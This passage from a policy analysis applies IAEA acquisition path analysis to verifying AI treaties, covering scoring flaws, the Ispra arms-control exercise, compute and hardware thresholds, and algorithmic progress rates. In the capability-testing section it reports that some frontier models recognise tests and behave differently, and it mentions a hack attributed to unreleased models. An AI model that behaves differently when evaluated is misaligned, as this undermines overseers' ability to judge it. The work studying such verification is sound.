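The grades are ordinal, so they rank steps without measuring the distance between them. A step graded 2 for time takes longer than one graded 1, but not necessarily twice as long, and the gap between 2 and 3 could be far larger than the gap between 1 and 2. Averaging treats all the gaps as equal. It also allows a good grade on one criterion to offset a bad grade on another. A step graded 3 for difficulty and 0 for both time and cost has a weight of 1, the same as a step graded 1 on everything. But a low cost helps little if a state's engineers can barely perform the step. Analysts can delete impossible steps before scoring, but this does not solve the problem for steps that are nearly impossible.

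Adding up the weights penalises paths with many steps. Paths 5 and 1509 both average 1.5 per step, but path 1509 has four times the total weight because it has four times as many steps. The top path ranks first because it has only one step, even though that step's weight of 2.33 out of a possible 3 makes it very unattractive to attempt.

Adding up the scores of a path's steps makes some sense for costs, and for the times of steps that a state must carry out one after another. It makes less sense for difficulty, because a project can fail on its hardest step however easy the rest are. The total also depends on how finely analysts divide the process. If they draw fuel manufacture as two edges instead of one, the total for every path through it will usually rise, although the state's task has not changed.

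The middle rankings are also sensitive to small changes in the grades. All path lengths are multiples of one-third, so many paths tie. Those ranked 58th to 68th all have a length of 5.33, and those ranked 73rd to 95th all have a length of 5.67. An expert who raised one grade by one point could move a path from the first group to the second. The path's target would fall only from 80% to 79%, so the targets are much less sensitive to such changes than the ranks.

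A less obvious problem is that each target depends on the state's best path. If the secret import in the case study became twice as attractive, with a length of 1.17, the target for path 5 would drop from 88% to 78%, even though path 5 would be just as easy and yield the same material. The best path also gets a 90% target in every state, whether it would take an advanced nuclear power a few months or a beginner many years. The IAEA's classes of near-, medium- and long-term paths avoid this because they are based on absolute times.

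The product rule is correct only if detection at one step is independent of detection at the others. On path 5, two steps with a 65% chance of detection each give a combined chance of 88%. But if inspectors would learn of both steps from the same informant, or if one deception would hide both, they would detect both or neither, and the combined chance would be 65%. Such dependence is likely in practice, because one government plans the whole operation. The rule also ignores dependence that helps inspectors. For example, two clues that are too weak to raise an alarm separately may do so together.

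### Estimating how long a state would need

Time is one of the three grades in this method, and it is central to the IAEA's method. In *The potential of open source information in supporting Acquisition Pathway Analysis*, Renda, Kim and colleagues call estimating it the most analytically challenging part of the process. They worked at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which supports the IAEA's work on path analysis.

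Diversion is the easiest kind of step to judge, because the material already exists and almost any state with a nuclear industry can move it safely. Misuse is harder to judge, because it depends on whether the state's engineers can modify the plant. For a secret facility, nearly everything can vary, including the money, staff, equipment and imports available to the state. Published studies disagree about enrichment. Some describe every technique as requiring large, expensive facilities, while another concludes that countries with little industry or technical skill could build a small centrifuge plant.

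Effort can greatly shorten a schedule. The plutonium works of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, would have taken nearly two decades in peacetime. The wartime managers needed less than half that time because they sped up the steps and ran many of them in parallel, so adding the step times together would have overestimated the total. Estimates can also be too short. Renda and colleagues cite research that tested project-management estimates against known nuclear programmes and found that the predicted dates tended to be wrong, because political motives and institutional obstacles often mattered more than engineering.

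In 2014 the IAEA counted a path as technically plausible only if the state could obtain a significant quantity within five years. But a study of American intelligence on foreign nuclear programmes suggested that analysts could underestimate a state's progress by about five years. A capability they placed five years away might already exist, and a path they screened out would receive no target. The agency's revised procedure includes a class for paths of five years or more.

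Renda, Kim and Cojazzi (2015) concluded that assessments of capability and completion time may be less objective than their supporters suggest. They proposed a sounder basis for deciding what is plausible, a formal treatment of each step's inherent difficulty, and an assessment of the uncertainty in the information analysts collect. Kim, Renda and Cojazzi (2016) reviewed the proposed methods and the historical evidence and found that time estimates can be highly uncertain and prone to bias. They warned that this could make safeguards less effective and less efficient.

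This kind of error would probably affect more than the time grade. If a state had already built a secret enrichment plant, experts who did not know about it would also overrate the remaining cost and difficulty. If this made the secret step on path 14 look two points worse than it was, the path's true length would be 2.33, the same as the best path's, and its target should be 90% instead of 83%, but a single grade would not show how wrong it might be.

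One response is to include the uncertainty in the calculation. *Evaluating Nuclear Fuel Cycles with Incomplete Knowledge* proposes estimating how likely particular pathways are with Bayesian analysis, which starts from initial probabilities and updates them as evidence arrives. This would show when the evidence is too weak to tell which of two paths is more likely, although someone still has to supply the initial probabilities.

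### Algorithms and analysts

Kim and colleagues say that whether algorithms should replace human judgement in this work is contentious and needs an evidence-based assessment. The case for algorithms is strongest for listing the paths. A person drawing a diagram would probably not find all 2,060 in the case study, and might overlook the ones that seemed far-fetched. An algorithm also gives the same output for the same inputs, whichever country is involved, which matters to the IAEA because member states have accused it of unfairness. If two analysts disagree, they can find the grade they differ on and argue about it.

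However, experts still choose the inputs, such as whether a secret plant scores a 2 or a 3, and exact arithmetic can make their guesses look more certain than they are. Any mistake in a standard formula would also affect the analysis of every state. The INMM article acknowledges that the game-theoretic version has many parameters, that these affect the result in complex ways, and that analysts need to understand the model well to use it.

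The article compares this version with a more qualitative one, in which analysts look at the performance targets and choose the technical objectives themselves. They can then rank a path higher when they see signs that a state may be pursuing it. The drawback is that another analyst might make different choices. In *Prioritizing Acquisition Pathways in the State Level Concept* (2012), Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States looked for an approach between the two. It ranked paths by a state's capabilities and assumed strategies, and considered relevant behaviour, such as transparency, while trying to avoid subjective judgements about the state itself. The laboratory later developed software for the analysis, which Miller presented at an IAEA symposium in *Capabilities of the Acquisition Path Analysis Tool* (2018).

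The IAEA now divides the work similarly between its Pathfinder software and the State evaluation group. It has not solved the problem of hidden steps, which dominates the case study. In 2018 it listed the ability to determine detection probabilities among its most urgent research needs. Its frequency-based targets for undeclared activities cannot be used in the product formula until someone estimates how likely each analysis or visit is to succeed.

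The IAEA reports that its revised procedure has given consistent and reproducible results. To check whether those results are accurate, the agency would need to know how far states had actually progressed, including any that were hiding their work.

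## What an agreement forbids and which states it binds

A route to a dangerous capability counts as an acquisition path only if following it would break an agreement. If Japan secretly enriched uranium for a weapon, it would violate its comprehensive safeguards agreement. If China took the same technical steps, it would not violate its agreement with the IAEA, which covers only material in selected facilities. Analysts therefore need to know what a state has promised before they can draw its paths. Negotiators have yet to choose among very different possible promises for AI.

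### Comprehensive and partial agreements

The IAEA has three kinds of safeguards agreement. The table lists what each one covers and which analysis goes with it, following the IAEA's 2014 description.

| Agreement | What it covers | What inspectors try to detect | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive | All nuclear material in all the state's peaceful activities | Diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared sites, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state | Acquisition path analysis |
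| Item-specific | Named material, facilities, equipment or components | Diversion of the material or misuse of the other items | Diversion path analysis |
| Voluntary offer (nuclear-weapon states) | Material in selected facilities | Withdrawal of material, except as the agreement allows | Diversion path analysis |

The Additional Protocol does not widen the scope of any of these agreements.

For a centrifuge plant under a voluntary offer agreement, the agency lists four possible violations. The state could secretly remove the natural uranium that enters the plant, the enriched product, the depleted leftovers, or uranium still being processed. All four concern the listed plant, and each year the agency concludes only that material in the selected facilities stayed in peaceful use or that the state withdrew it as the agreement permits.

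An AI agreement that covered only declared data centres would support the same narrow analysis. Analysts could list the ways to cheat at each site, such as running an unreported training job, reporting a large job as a small one, removing chips, or copying a restricted model off the site. They could not include a secret data centre, because building one would not violate the agreement. If inspectors found nothing wrong, they could vouch only for the declared sites, not for the state as a whole.

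Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, imagines a wider agreement between the United States and China. Each country would have to declare in advance any training run that used more than a set amount of compute on specified chips, and could not carry out such a run without monitoring. The next table compares this design with an invented agreement that bans undeclared large training runs only at listed data centres.

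| Action | Listed data centres only | All large training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Secretly train a large model at a listed data centre | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Secretly train a large model at an unlisted data centre | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Copy another country's finished model | Allowed | Allowed |
| Improve a model through many small training runs | Allowed | Allowed, unless the agreement adds the runs together |

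Daley's agreement would justify a search for secret data centres anywhere in either country, but it would not cover a stolen model. Daley also points out that some models gain new abilities without another training run, by using more compute when they answer. A ban on having any model above a set level of capability could make all four actions violations. Inspectors would then need the full analysis, and would have to search for much more without knowing where to look.

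### An exercise with two nuclear-armed states

The IAEA designed acquisition path analysis for countries that have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. The leading AI states already have advanced models, so an agreement between them might have more in common with a treaty between nuclear powers. *Systems Approach to Arms Control Verification* (Allen, Dreicer and colleagues, 2015) describes the closest precedent, an exercise held in November 2014 at the European Commission's research centre in Ispra, Italy. The paper's authors included Listner and staff from British and American nuclear weapons laboratories.

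Allen and colleagues adapted the path graph for states with nuclear weapons by adding edges for diversion from the military fuel cycle and for military processing, in which the state works on material in its military plants. In their version, analysts also leave out the edge for producing material at an undeclared plant if doing so violates no obligation, which may be the case when a state has no comprehensive agreement.

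Permitted military steps stay in the graph with a detection probability of zero, because inspectors do not need to monitor them. A path can therefore be detected only at its forbidden steps. Suppose an AI agreement forbids only undeclared large training runs, and a state's path consists of buying chips, building a data centre, collecting data and training a model. The first three steps are permitted, so to have a 90% chance of detecting the path, inspectors need a 90% chance of detecting the training run. If the agreement forbade all four steps and detection was equally likely at each, they would need a chance of only about 44% at each step.

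The authors considered three situations:

- If a state has a complete military fuel cycle outside safeguards, it has no need to misuse its civilian plants, and inspectors may not need to spend any effort on them.
- If the military cycle has gaps, the state might use civilian plants to fill them, so inspectors should concentrate on those plants.
- If a treaty also restricts the military plants, those plants become attractive places to cheat and need much more monitoring.

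The scoring formula from Listner's method handles the first situation poorly. Suppose the lawful military path has a length of 1 and the best forbidden path has a length of 3. The forbidden path then has a payoff of 0.33 and a target of 75%, even though the state could get the same material lawfully and more easily. The formula counts the full value of the material, but it should count only how much the state would gain by cheating.

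The same problem could undermine an AI agreement that exempted military data centres. If a government could lawfully train any model it wanted on military chips, inspecting commercial data centres would do little to limit what it could build. Inspections would matter more if the military had too few chips of its own and needed to use commercial ones.

### From 500 deployed warheads to 660

At Ispra, verification specialists worked with an invented treaty between two nuclear-armed states. It capped each side's total arsenal at its existing level and its deployed warheads at 500. Both states had a full weapons industry, from material production to several kinds of delivery system. The specialists looked for ways one state could cheat. In the adapted graph, a node could be a weapon's status, such as "in reserve" or "deployed", and an edge could be the process of moving it between statuses.

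In one example, the state takes declared warheads out of reserve and loads them onto declared reserve aircraft. This raises the number of deployed warheads from 500 to 660. The state has produced no material, built no secret plant and hidden no warheads. It was allowed to have both the warheads and the aircraft as long as they stayed in reserve.

The usual grades for difficulty, cost and time were less informative for these states. They were able to deploy or build more warheads, and their national budgets might already cover the cost. Time was ambiguous because a state preparing for a crisis might want to deploy many warheads within days, while another might prefer to build up a hidden stockpile over many years, so a rule that always gives faster paths a better score would be wrong. The paths also depend on whether a state wants more weapons or more sophisticated ones. In AI, the corresponding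 choice is between running more copies of an existing model and training a better one.

The participants also found that the treaty lacked verification objectives. The IAEA can organise its analysis around a significant quantity of material, but nobody had defined a significant number of warheads. One or two extra warheads might not threaten a state that faces 500, yet finding even one could be a sign of cheating on a larger scale. Allen and colleagues suggest considering two thresholds, one for detection and one for the number that would affect the strategic balance. The parties might disagree about both, and an excess that was tolerable with 500 warheads deployed might be too high after deep cuts. Analysts would face the same problem with an AI agreement, because they cannot set detection targets until the parties decide how large a violation must be to matter.

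Lawful activity could also hide cheating. Work on warheads would be a strong warning sign in a country that had promised not to have any, but it is routine in a nuclear-armed state. Inspectors would have to know how much activity to expect before they could recognise an excess. Allen and colleagues conclude that monitoring permitted activities might need to be considerably more intrusive than under past or present agreements.

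This conclusion fits poorly with the rule that permitted steps need no monitoring. The zero makes sense in the formula, because seeing a lawful step does not reveal a violation, but it is a poor guide to where inspectors should look. In the AI example, they might need to know how many chips a company lawfully owns to notice that some are missing.

The exercise did not test whether the scores work. The invented treaty specified no inspection measures, so the participants could not calculate detection probabilities for whole paths. Allen and colleagues propose using the paths earlier, to find out where a future treaty would most need monitoring and what the monitoring equipment would have to do. Negotiators of an AI treaty could do the same before agreeing on a text.

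### States that already have advanced models

The United States may already have AI models that an agreement would forbid. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The comparison comes from unnamed sources, but some of the models' results are public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years.

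An agreement that banned models above a certain level might therefore put a party in violation on the day it took effect. Negotiators could require the destruction of existing models, set the limit above them, or allow the models but restrict their use. The last option resembles the invented treaty at Ispra, with unreleased models in place of reserve warheads. A company might declare a powerful model and agree to keep it in storage. If it then loaded the model onto chips in a declared data centre, it could break the agreement without training anything or buying hardware.

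The comparison is limited because deploying 160 extra warheads takes 160 physical objects and the aircraft to carry them, whereas one file of weights can supply as many running copies as the available chips allow. Inspectors would therefore learn little about the possible scale of a violation from counting stored models, and would have to count chips as well.

The boundary between reserve and deployment is also less clear for AI models than for warheads, which do nothing in storage, because a company can use an unreleased model every day for its own research. Mills writes that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some insiders favour keeping the most powerful models inside the companies, but Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." An agreement that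 restricted only public release would leave internal use lawful, so analysts would have to give that use a detection probability of zero, however dangerous it was.

### When companies own the models and chips

The IAEA's agreements are with states, even where companies run the nuclear plants, and it plans for the possibility that a government itself is cheating. Daley expects a similar structure for AI, in which states make the promises and national laws require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records. However, each of these organisations has its own secrets and incentives.

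This makes it harder to tell who is cheating. A government might order a company to break the agreement, or a company might hide a training run from both its own government and inspectors. A government might also seize a model from a company that wanted to comply. Inspectors could rely on the national regulator's help only if the company was acting alone, and they might not know at first whether it was.

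Companies and governments could also respond differently to the same chance of getting caught. In the scoring method, the less a party fears exposure, the higher the chance of detection needed to deter it. A company that expected only a small fine might be very hard to deter, but a lower chance of detection might be enough if its directors expected to go to prison. Governments could therefore reduce the need for inspections by setting heavy penalties for companies, but those penalties would not deter a government that had ordered the violation.

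The end of the path also depends on whether a company's model counts as the state's. If the agreement forbids such a model anywhere in the country, the path is complete when the company finishes training. If it forbids only government possession, the path has another step, in which the government obtains the model through a contract, a legal order or force. That step could be very short. It might also leave few traces, because the government could use the model while it stayed on the company's servers.

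Analysts would still need to draw paths for the country as a whole. One company might have enough chips, another the best training methods, and a third the most useful data. None of them could complete the path alone, but a government could make them work together. Analysts who studied each company separately would miss this path.

A comprehensive nuclear agreement covers material in a state's territory, under its jurisdiction, or under its control anywhere. An AI agreement would need similarly broad wording, because a company based in one country could train a model on rented chips in another. Daley acknowledges that, for this reason, an agreement between the United States and China alone would not be enough, and that other countries with relevant chips and cloud services would have to cooperate.

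### Equal rules and unequal inspections

Even if the parties agreed on what to forbid, they might object to inspectors treating them differently. This was a central complaint when some governments challenged the State-level concept in 2012. According to Mayhew, some thought that considering a state's accounting system would disadvantage developing countries, which were less likely to have advanced ones. One government feared, mistakenly in Mayhew's view, that it would lose the agency's conclusion that all its material was in peaceful use if it was assessed poorly.

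The IAEA replied that it uses the same objectives and procedures for all states with the same type of agreement. Even so, the amount of inspection can differ greatly between those states. In 2014, the 53 states with both the broader conclusion and tailored plans held 75% of safeguarded material and accounted for about half of the safeguards budget. The 55 states with a comprehensive agreement but no Additional Protocol held only 2% of the material and accounted for more than 20% of the budget. Per unit of material, the agency spent at least 15 times as much on the second group. This difference is not necessarily unfair, because states without the Protocol give inspectors less information and access.

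Governments sometimes accept unequal treatment of other countries. Russia was among the leading critics of the State-level concept, partly because it feared political judgements. Yet TASS reports that Russia's envoy in Vienna, Mikhail Ulyanov, wants stronger inspections in Western countries that have no nuclear weapons but publicly discuss developing them. That would base inspections on a country's stated intentions, which acquisition path analysis deliberately leaves out.

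The United States and China would probably have the same type of AI agreement, but the country with more chips or better models would have shorter paths and so face more inspections. Its government could describe this as a penalty for being ahead. Giving each side the same number of inspections would be simplest, but any fixed number would be a political choice. In early 1963, as Daley recounts, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a nuclear test ban while the United States asked for seven, and neither figure came from a technical calculation. An equal quota would also give up the main benefit of path analysis, which is sending inspectors where they are most useful. A compromise would be to give both countries the same overall quota and use path analysis to allocate the visits within each country.

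### Intelligence from other governments

Critics also feared that the agency would rely on intelligence from rival states. In 2011 its board had found Syria in breach of its obligations, largely on the basis of information from the United States. Three years later, the Russian diplomat Grigory Berdennikov warned that the agency's staff could become a "supranational structure tasked to collect and analyse intelligence information" (quoted by Mayhew).

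The agency responds that it checks such information before acting on it, and that most of its evidence comes from states' own reports and from inspections. Each year it receives about 700,000 accounting entries and about 150 reports of refused nuclear purchases, which are one kind of information that other governments supply. Yukiya Amano, then the agency's director general, said in 2019 that some information from outside parties had been wrong. Mayhew considers the critics' fear unfounded and notes that the IAEA quickly rejected falsified information that the United States used to justify invading Iraq.

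The Iraq case is good evidence that the agency can resist pressure from a powerful member. The small share of outside information is weaker evidence, because a single tip can lead inspectors to a secret site that thousands of accounting entries would not reveal. Critics can reasonably worry about who chooses which tips to send, even if every tip the agency acts on is true.

Under an AI agreement between the United States and China, the most important intelligence about each country might come from the other. The inspectorate would need it to find secret data centres, but the accused government could dismiss every tip as an attempt to gain access to its laboratories. The two countries already disagree over nuclear cases. According to Arms Control Today's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, the United States co-sponsored a resolution in November 2025 urging Iran to comply fully with safeguards,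 and China voted against it. The resolution passed with 19 of the board's 35 votes. A two-member body would have no majority to settle such a dispute, so the two countries would need to agree beforehand on what evidence justifies a visit. Mayhew writes that the IAEA can act on an allegation only if it concerns a specific location that inspectors can reach, and that rule could be a starting point for their agreement.

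### Plans that the inspected state cannot read

In 2012 Russia also accused the IAEA's staff of making decisions "behind closed doors". Mayhew rejects the charge but accepts that the agency had explained the concept poorly. After six technical meetings with member states in 2014, a second, much longer report got a better reception.

The agency discusses relevant parts of its internal plans with the state concerned, especially those that involve inspections on its territory, but does not share the full plans. In NTI's *The Future of IAEA Safeguards* (2020), experts from Russia, the United States and other countries objected that nobody outside the agency's staff had assessed whether the plans were effective. They also noted that the path analysis depended on each team's judgement of a state's abilities. The experts did not always divide by nationality, and Russians and Americans who had worked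 at the IAEA often agreed. The group's proposals included standard methods for estimating how long a path would take, which the agency has since introduced, and more detailed reporting on each state.

The use of State-level approaches is still disputed. Russia's Permanent Mission to the UN says it is "merely an experiment" until the IAEA submits a full report for its board to decide on.

Secrecy has a practical use, because a government that knew which paths had the weakest coverage could choose one of them. But this is more a reason to hide the inspection plan than the method. Some of the experts in the NTI report judged that the agency's internal procedures were not particularly sensitive and that it could describe them more fully. An AI inspectorate could likewise publish its scoring rules and keep its inspection schedule secret. If it chose visits at random, it might even be able to share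 the probability of each inspection, because a government still would not know which site came next.

The grades would be harder to share. To estimate how quickly an American company could train a forbidden model, analysts might need details of its chips, methods and unfinished work. The US government would want to check that the assessment was fair but would not want China to see it, and China would have the same concern about its own companies. Each government would also want proof that the other was getting equal scrutiny. Daley proposes that monitoring systems separate evidence of compliance from other sensitive information, and let the inspected party check what the systems collected and disclosed. Daley considers it still conjecture that this can work for large AI data centres against a determined state.

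## Defining the end point: how much capability and how much warning

For the IAEA, a path ends when a state has enough material that inspectors can no longer rule out a nuclear explosive. Physics largely fixes that amount, so analysts can use the same 8 kilograms of plutonium every year. AI has no such constant. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) recommends acting early because nobody knows what a model will be able to do until someone has trained it, and governments may recognise a critical threshold only after passing it. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that studies how to halt dangerous AI development.

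Analysts could place the end point at a training run of a certain size, a model that passes a test of dangerous abilities, or enough hardware to run a capable model at large scale.

### A training run above a compute threshold

Most existing rules use a compute threshold, which is set by the number of calculations (FLOP) used to train a model. According to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews other laws and proposals, including a vetoed Californian bill. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for treaties or their verification, only four of which specify thresholds.

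| Law or proposal | Training compute | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | 10²⁵ FLOP | Extra obligations for the developer |
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10²⁶ FLOP | Reporting to the government |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10²⁶ FLOP | Coverage by the bill |
| Scher and colleagues' draft treaty | 10²² FLOP | Monitoring |
| | 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| Al Ramiah's proposal | 10²⁵ FLOP | Ban |
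| Miotti's and Aguirre's proposals | 10²⁵ FLOP | Licensing or monitoring |
| | 10²⁷ FLOP | Ban |

The compute limits in the proposed bans differ by a factor of 1,000, as if one expert set the significant quantity of plutonium at 8 kilograms and another at 8 tonnes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes the strictest ban, with a limit slightly below the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025.

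The developer knows how much compute a run used, but inspectors would have to reconstruct it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method called compute accounting, in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips do and verifiers check it, partly by repeating some of the work. The operator then shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. Repeating the work would require a data centre that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

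A threshold also needs a rule for adding training runs together. Two thefts of 4 kilograms of plutonium add up to a significant quantity, but two models each trained with half the permitted compute do not combine into one better model. However, a state could stop a run just below the limit, move the weights and resume training elsewhere, so inspectors would need to count all the compute ever used to train a set of weights. They could not determine this from the weights alone, whereas they can measure a quantity of plutonium without knowing its history.

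The main weakness of a compute limit is that compute is only a proxy for danger. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that even perfect proof that a run stayed below a limit does not show that the limit prevents the harm it was meant to prevent. Someone has to establish separately whether it does, and the answer changes as training methods improve.

### A model that passes a dangerous-capability test

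Testing a model directly avoids relying on the proxy. For instance, testers could measure how much a model helps a novice with a biological weapon, and the path would end when a state had the weights of a model that scored above a set level. Developers and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute already run such tests. However, Rost (2026) reports in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that the institute cannot compel access to a model and depends on companies' voluntary cooperation.

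Tests can show that a model has an ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. A poor result might mean that the testers asked the wrong questions or that the model recognised the test and behaved differently, problems that an inspector measuring isotopes does not face. Rost reports that some frontier models can recognise tests with up to 80% accuracy.

Inspectors would also need to know that they were testing the right model. Scher and Thiergart suggest using secure hardware to check that the tested weights match those in use, although existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. This check would not reveal a second model in a hidden facility.

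A general capability score would be easier to standardise, and an agreement could forbid models above a given score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines results from 38 tests to place 179 models on one scale, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. But some models in the study did better on coding tests and worse on image tests than their overall scores predicted. A model specialised in biology might likewise be dangerous at a low overall score.

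The most serious drawback is that testing has to wait until a model is finished. Barnett writes that the weights of the leading open models take up only about a terabyte, that ordinary training leaves many copies on many chips, and that nobody has solved how to verify deletion. Inspectors who find a forbidden model therefore cannot establish that they have every copy, whereas they can weigh diverted plutonium and put it back under seal.

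### Enough hardware to run a model at scale

The third possible end point is a quantity of hardware, measured in chips or in calculations per second (FLOP/s). *How to Catch a GPU* compares proposed limits. Miotti's proposal would regulate hardware above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and prohibit it at 10¹⁹. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so these limits equal about 100 and 10,000 chips. Aguirre's limits are ten times higher. Scher and colleagues would start monitoring at 16 H100s.

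Chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, and outsiders can estimate the size of the largest sites. *Trends in AI* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, puts the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of that capacity, or the equivalent of about 105,000 H100s.

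A state can use the same chips for an ordinary chatbot or a forbidden model, so a chip count shows only what the state could do. The count also matters less for some dangers than for others. Barnett estimates that a frontier model might take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. A single copy might be enough to help design a weapon. A hardware limit is more useful against dangers that need many copies at once, such as a large cyberattack campaign.

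Hardware limits become outdated too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given test score falls five- to tenfold a year, and attributes about a threefold yearly fall to better algorithms. If the hardware needed to run a model fell by two-thirds each year, a job that took 900 chips would take 100 after two years. A limit set in calculations per second would also miss improvements in memory and in the links between chips. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

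An inspectorate could combine these measures, since none is sufficient alone. Tests on declared models would show how much compute it currently takes to produce a dangerous one. The inspectorate would use that figure to set the training threshold, which gives inspectors an activity to look for before a model exists. Hardware counts would let them estimate the largest hidden run possible.

### Why a fixed threshold decays

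If better algorithms and data halve the compute needed for a given capability every T months, the amount needed after t months is:

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/T)

Here C₀ is the amount of compute needed at the start. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today and T is 8 months. After two years, or three halvings, the same capability will take 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A treaty that still banned only training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP would allow a state to build an equally capable model with an eighth of the permitted compute.

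The result depends heavily on T. The newest estimate, from October 2026, is in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), which pooled four studies and estimated an improvement of about 2.5-fold a year. That makes T about 9 months, so 10²⁶ FLOP becomes 1.6 × 10²⁵ after two years. But Tadepalli was estimating how fast AI models become cheaper to run, so half the weight goes to a study of running costs, and the other half to studies of training that mostly cover 2012 to 2023.

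Estimates that concentrate on recent training are higher. Ho and colleagues found that the training compute needed for a given capability score fell sixfold a year, with a range from no fall to fiftyfold. They excluded distilled models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold for all training, including the later stages that turn a raw predictor into a useful model, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at models from 2023 to 2025 that reached an existing level of capability with less compute than any earlier model. It found a fall of 16-fold or 60-fold, depending on how it averaged the results. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* found a much smaller fall, 1.6-fold, when the amount of data and model size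 stayed the same.

| Estimate | Annual fall in compute needed | Halving time (T) | 10²⁶ FLOP after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6-fold | 18 months | 3.9 × 10²⁵ |
| Tadepalli | 2.5-fold | 9 months | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 4.6 months | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 3.6 months | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |
| MIRI (lower) | 16-fold | 3 months | 3.9 × 10²³ |
| MIRI (higher) | 60-fold | 2 months | 2.8 × 10²² |

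The highest and lowest figures in the last column differ by a factor of about 1,400. Epoch AI attributes this to scarce data, since companies often do not disclose how much compute they used and tests quickly become too easy to be useful for tracking progress over several years. Some of the trend lines are based on only a few models.

The higher estimates are probably more relevant to a treaty, because they measure how quickly others can reproduce an existing capability, and a state breaking an agreement would often be doing that. The 60-fold figure is extreme, however, and even its author expects about 20-fold over the following year. The tenfold guess seems a reasonable basis for planning if analysts also try the slower and faster rates.

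A treaty's threshold may also decay more slowly if the treaty stops training runs from growing. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the measured progress may come from a few innovations that save more compute in larger runs. In its experiments, according to Epoch AI, a modern design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Two such innovations made up 88% of the estimated progress, measured on a logarithmic scale. If this is right, much of the measured improvement came from bigger training runs, and progress would slow if runs stopped growing.

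This evidence is suggestive but thin. The experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the paper extended the results to runs 100,000 times larger. Epoch AI notes that models recently improved a good deal without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily. Relying on slow decay in a treaty would be a considerable risk.

### Further training and more computing at the time of use

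A state could improve an existing model instead of training a new one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower set of examples, typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for initial training. The fine-tuning run could therefore fall far below the threshold for a new model.

Scher and colleagues deal with this through a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of models that predate the agreement. They count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Developers had openly released many of these, so the agreement could not stop people from using them. The limit is meant to prevent large modifications, but small ones would remain legal.

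Extra computing at the time of use is harder to capture because it may involve no training. A system can try a problem many times and select the best answer, or work through a longer chain of reasoning. Ansari suggests that a capability that would otherwise need 10²⁶ FLOP of training might need only 10²⁴ with these techniques, though these figures are only illustrative. None of the EU, US or British rules Ansari reviews imposes obligations on this kind of computing.

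Analysts could include it by dividing the threshold by a factor g, the amount of training compute that extra computing at the time of use can replace:

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/T) / g

With Tadepalli's rate and a g of 10, the 10²⁶ FLOP in the example falls to 1.6 × 10²⁴ after two years instead of 1.6 × 10²⁵. The value of g probably varies by task. Repeated attempts help most when a computer can check the answers, as in programming, and less when checking requires a laboratory experiment. The need for extra computing may also help inspectors because, as Barnett observes, if dangerous use takes a great deal of compute, it may be possible only in large data centres that they already monitor.

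### How much warning a training run gives

The IAEA's timeliness goals depend on how quickly a state could turn diverted material into a weapon. The nearest equivalent for AI is the length of the forbidden training run:

run length = C / (number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of its top speed that a chip achieves in practice. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10¹⁵ calculations per second, would complete 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days. With 10,000 chips, the run would take about 289 days. The table extends the calculation to other sizes.

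| Chips | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 7.9 years |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 29 days |
| 1,500,000 (Colossus 2) | 28 minutes | 4.6 hours | 1.9 days |

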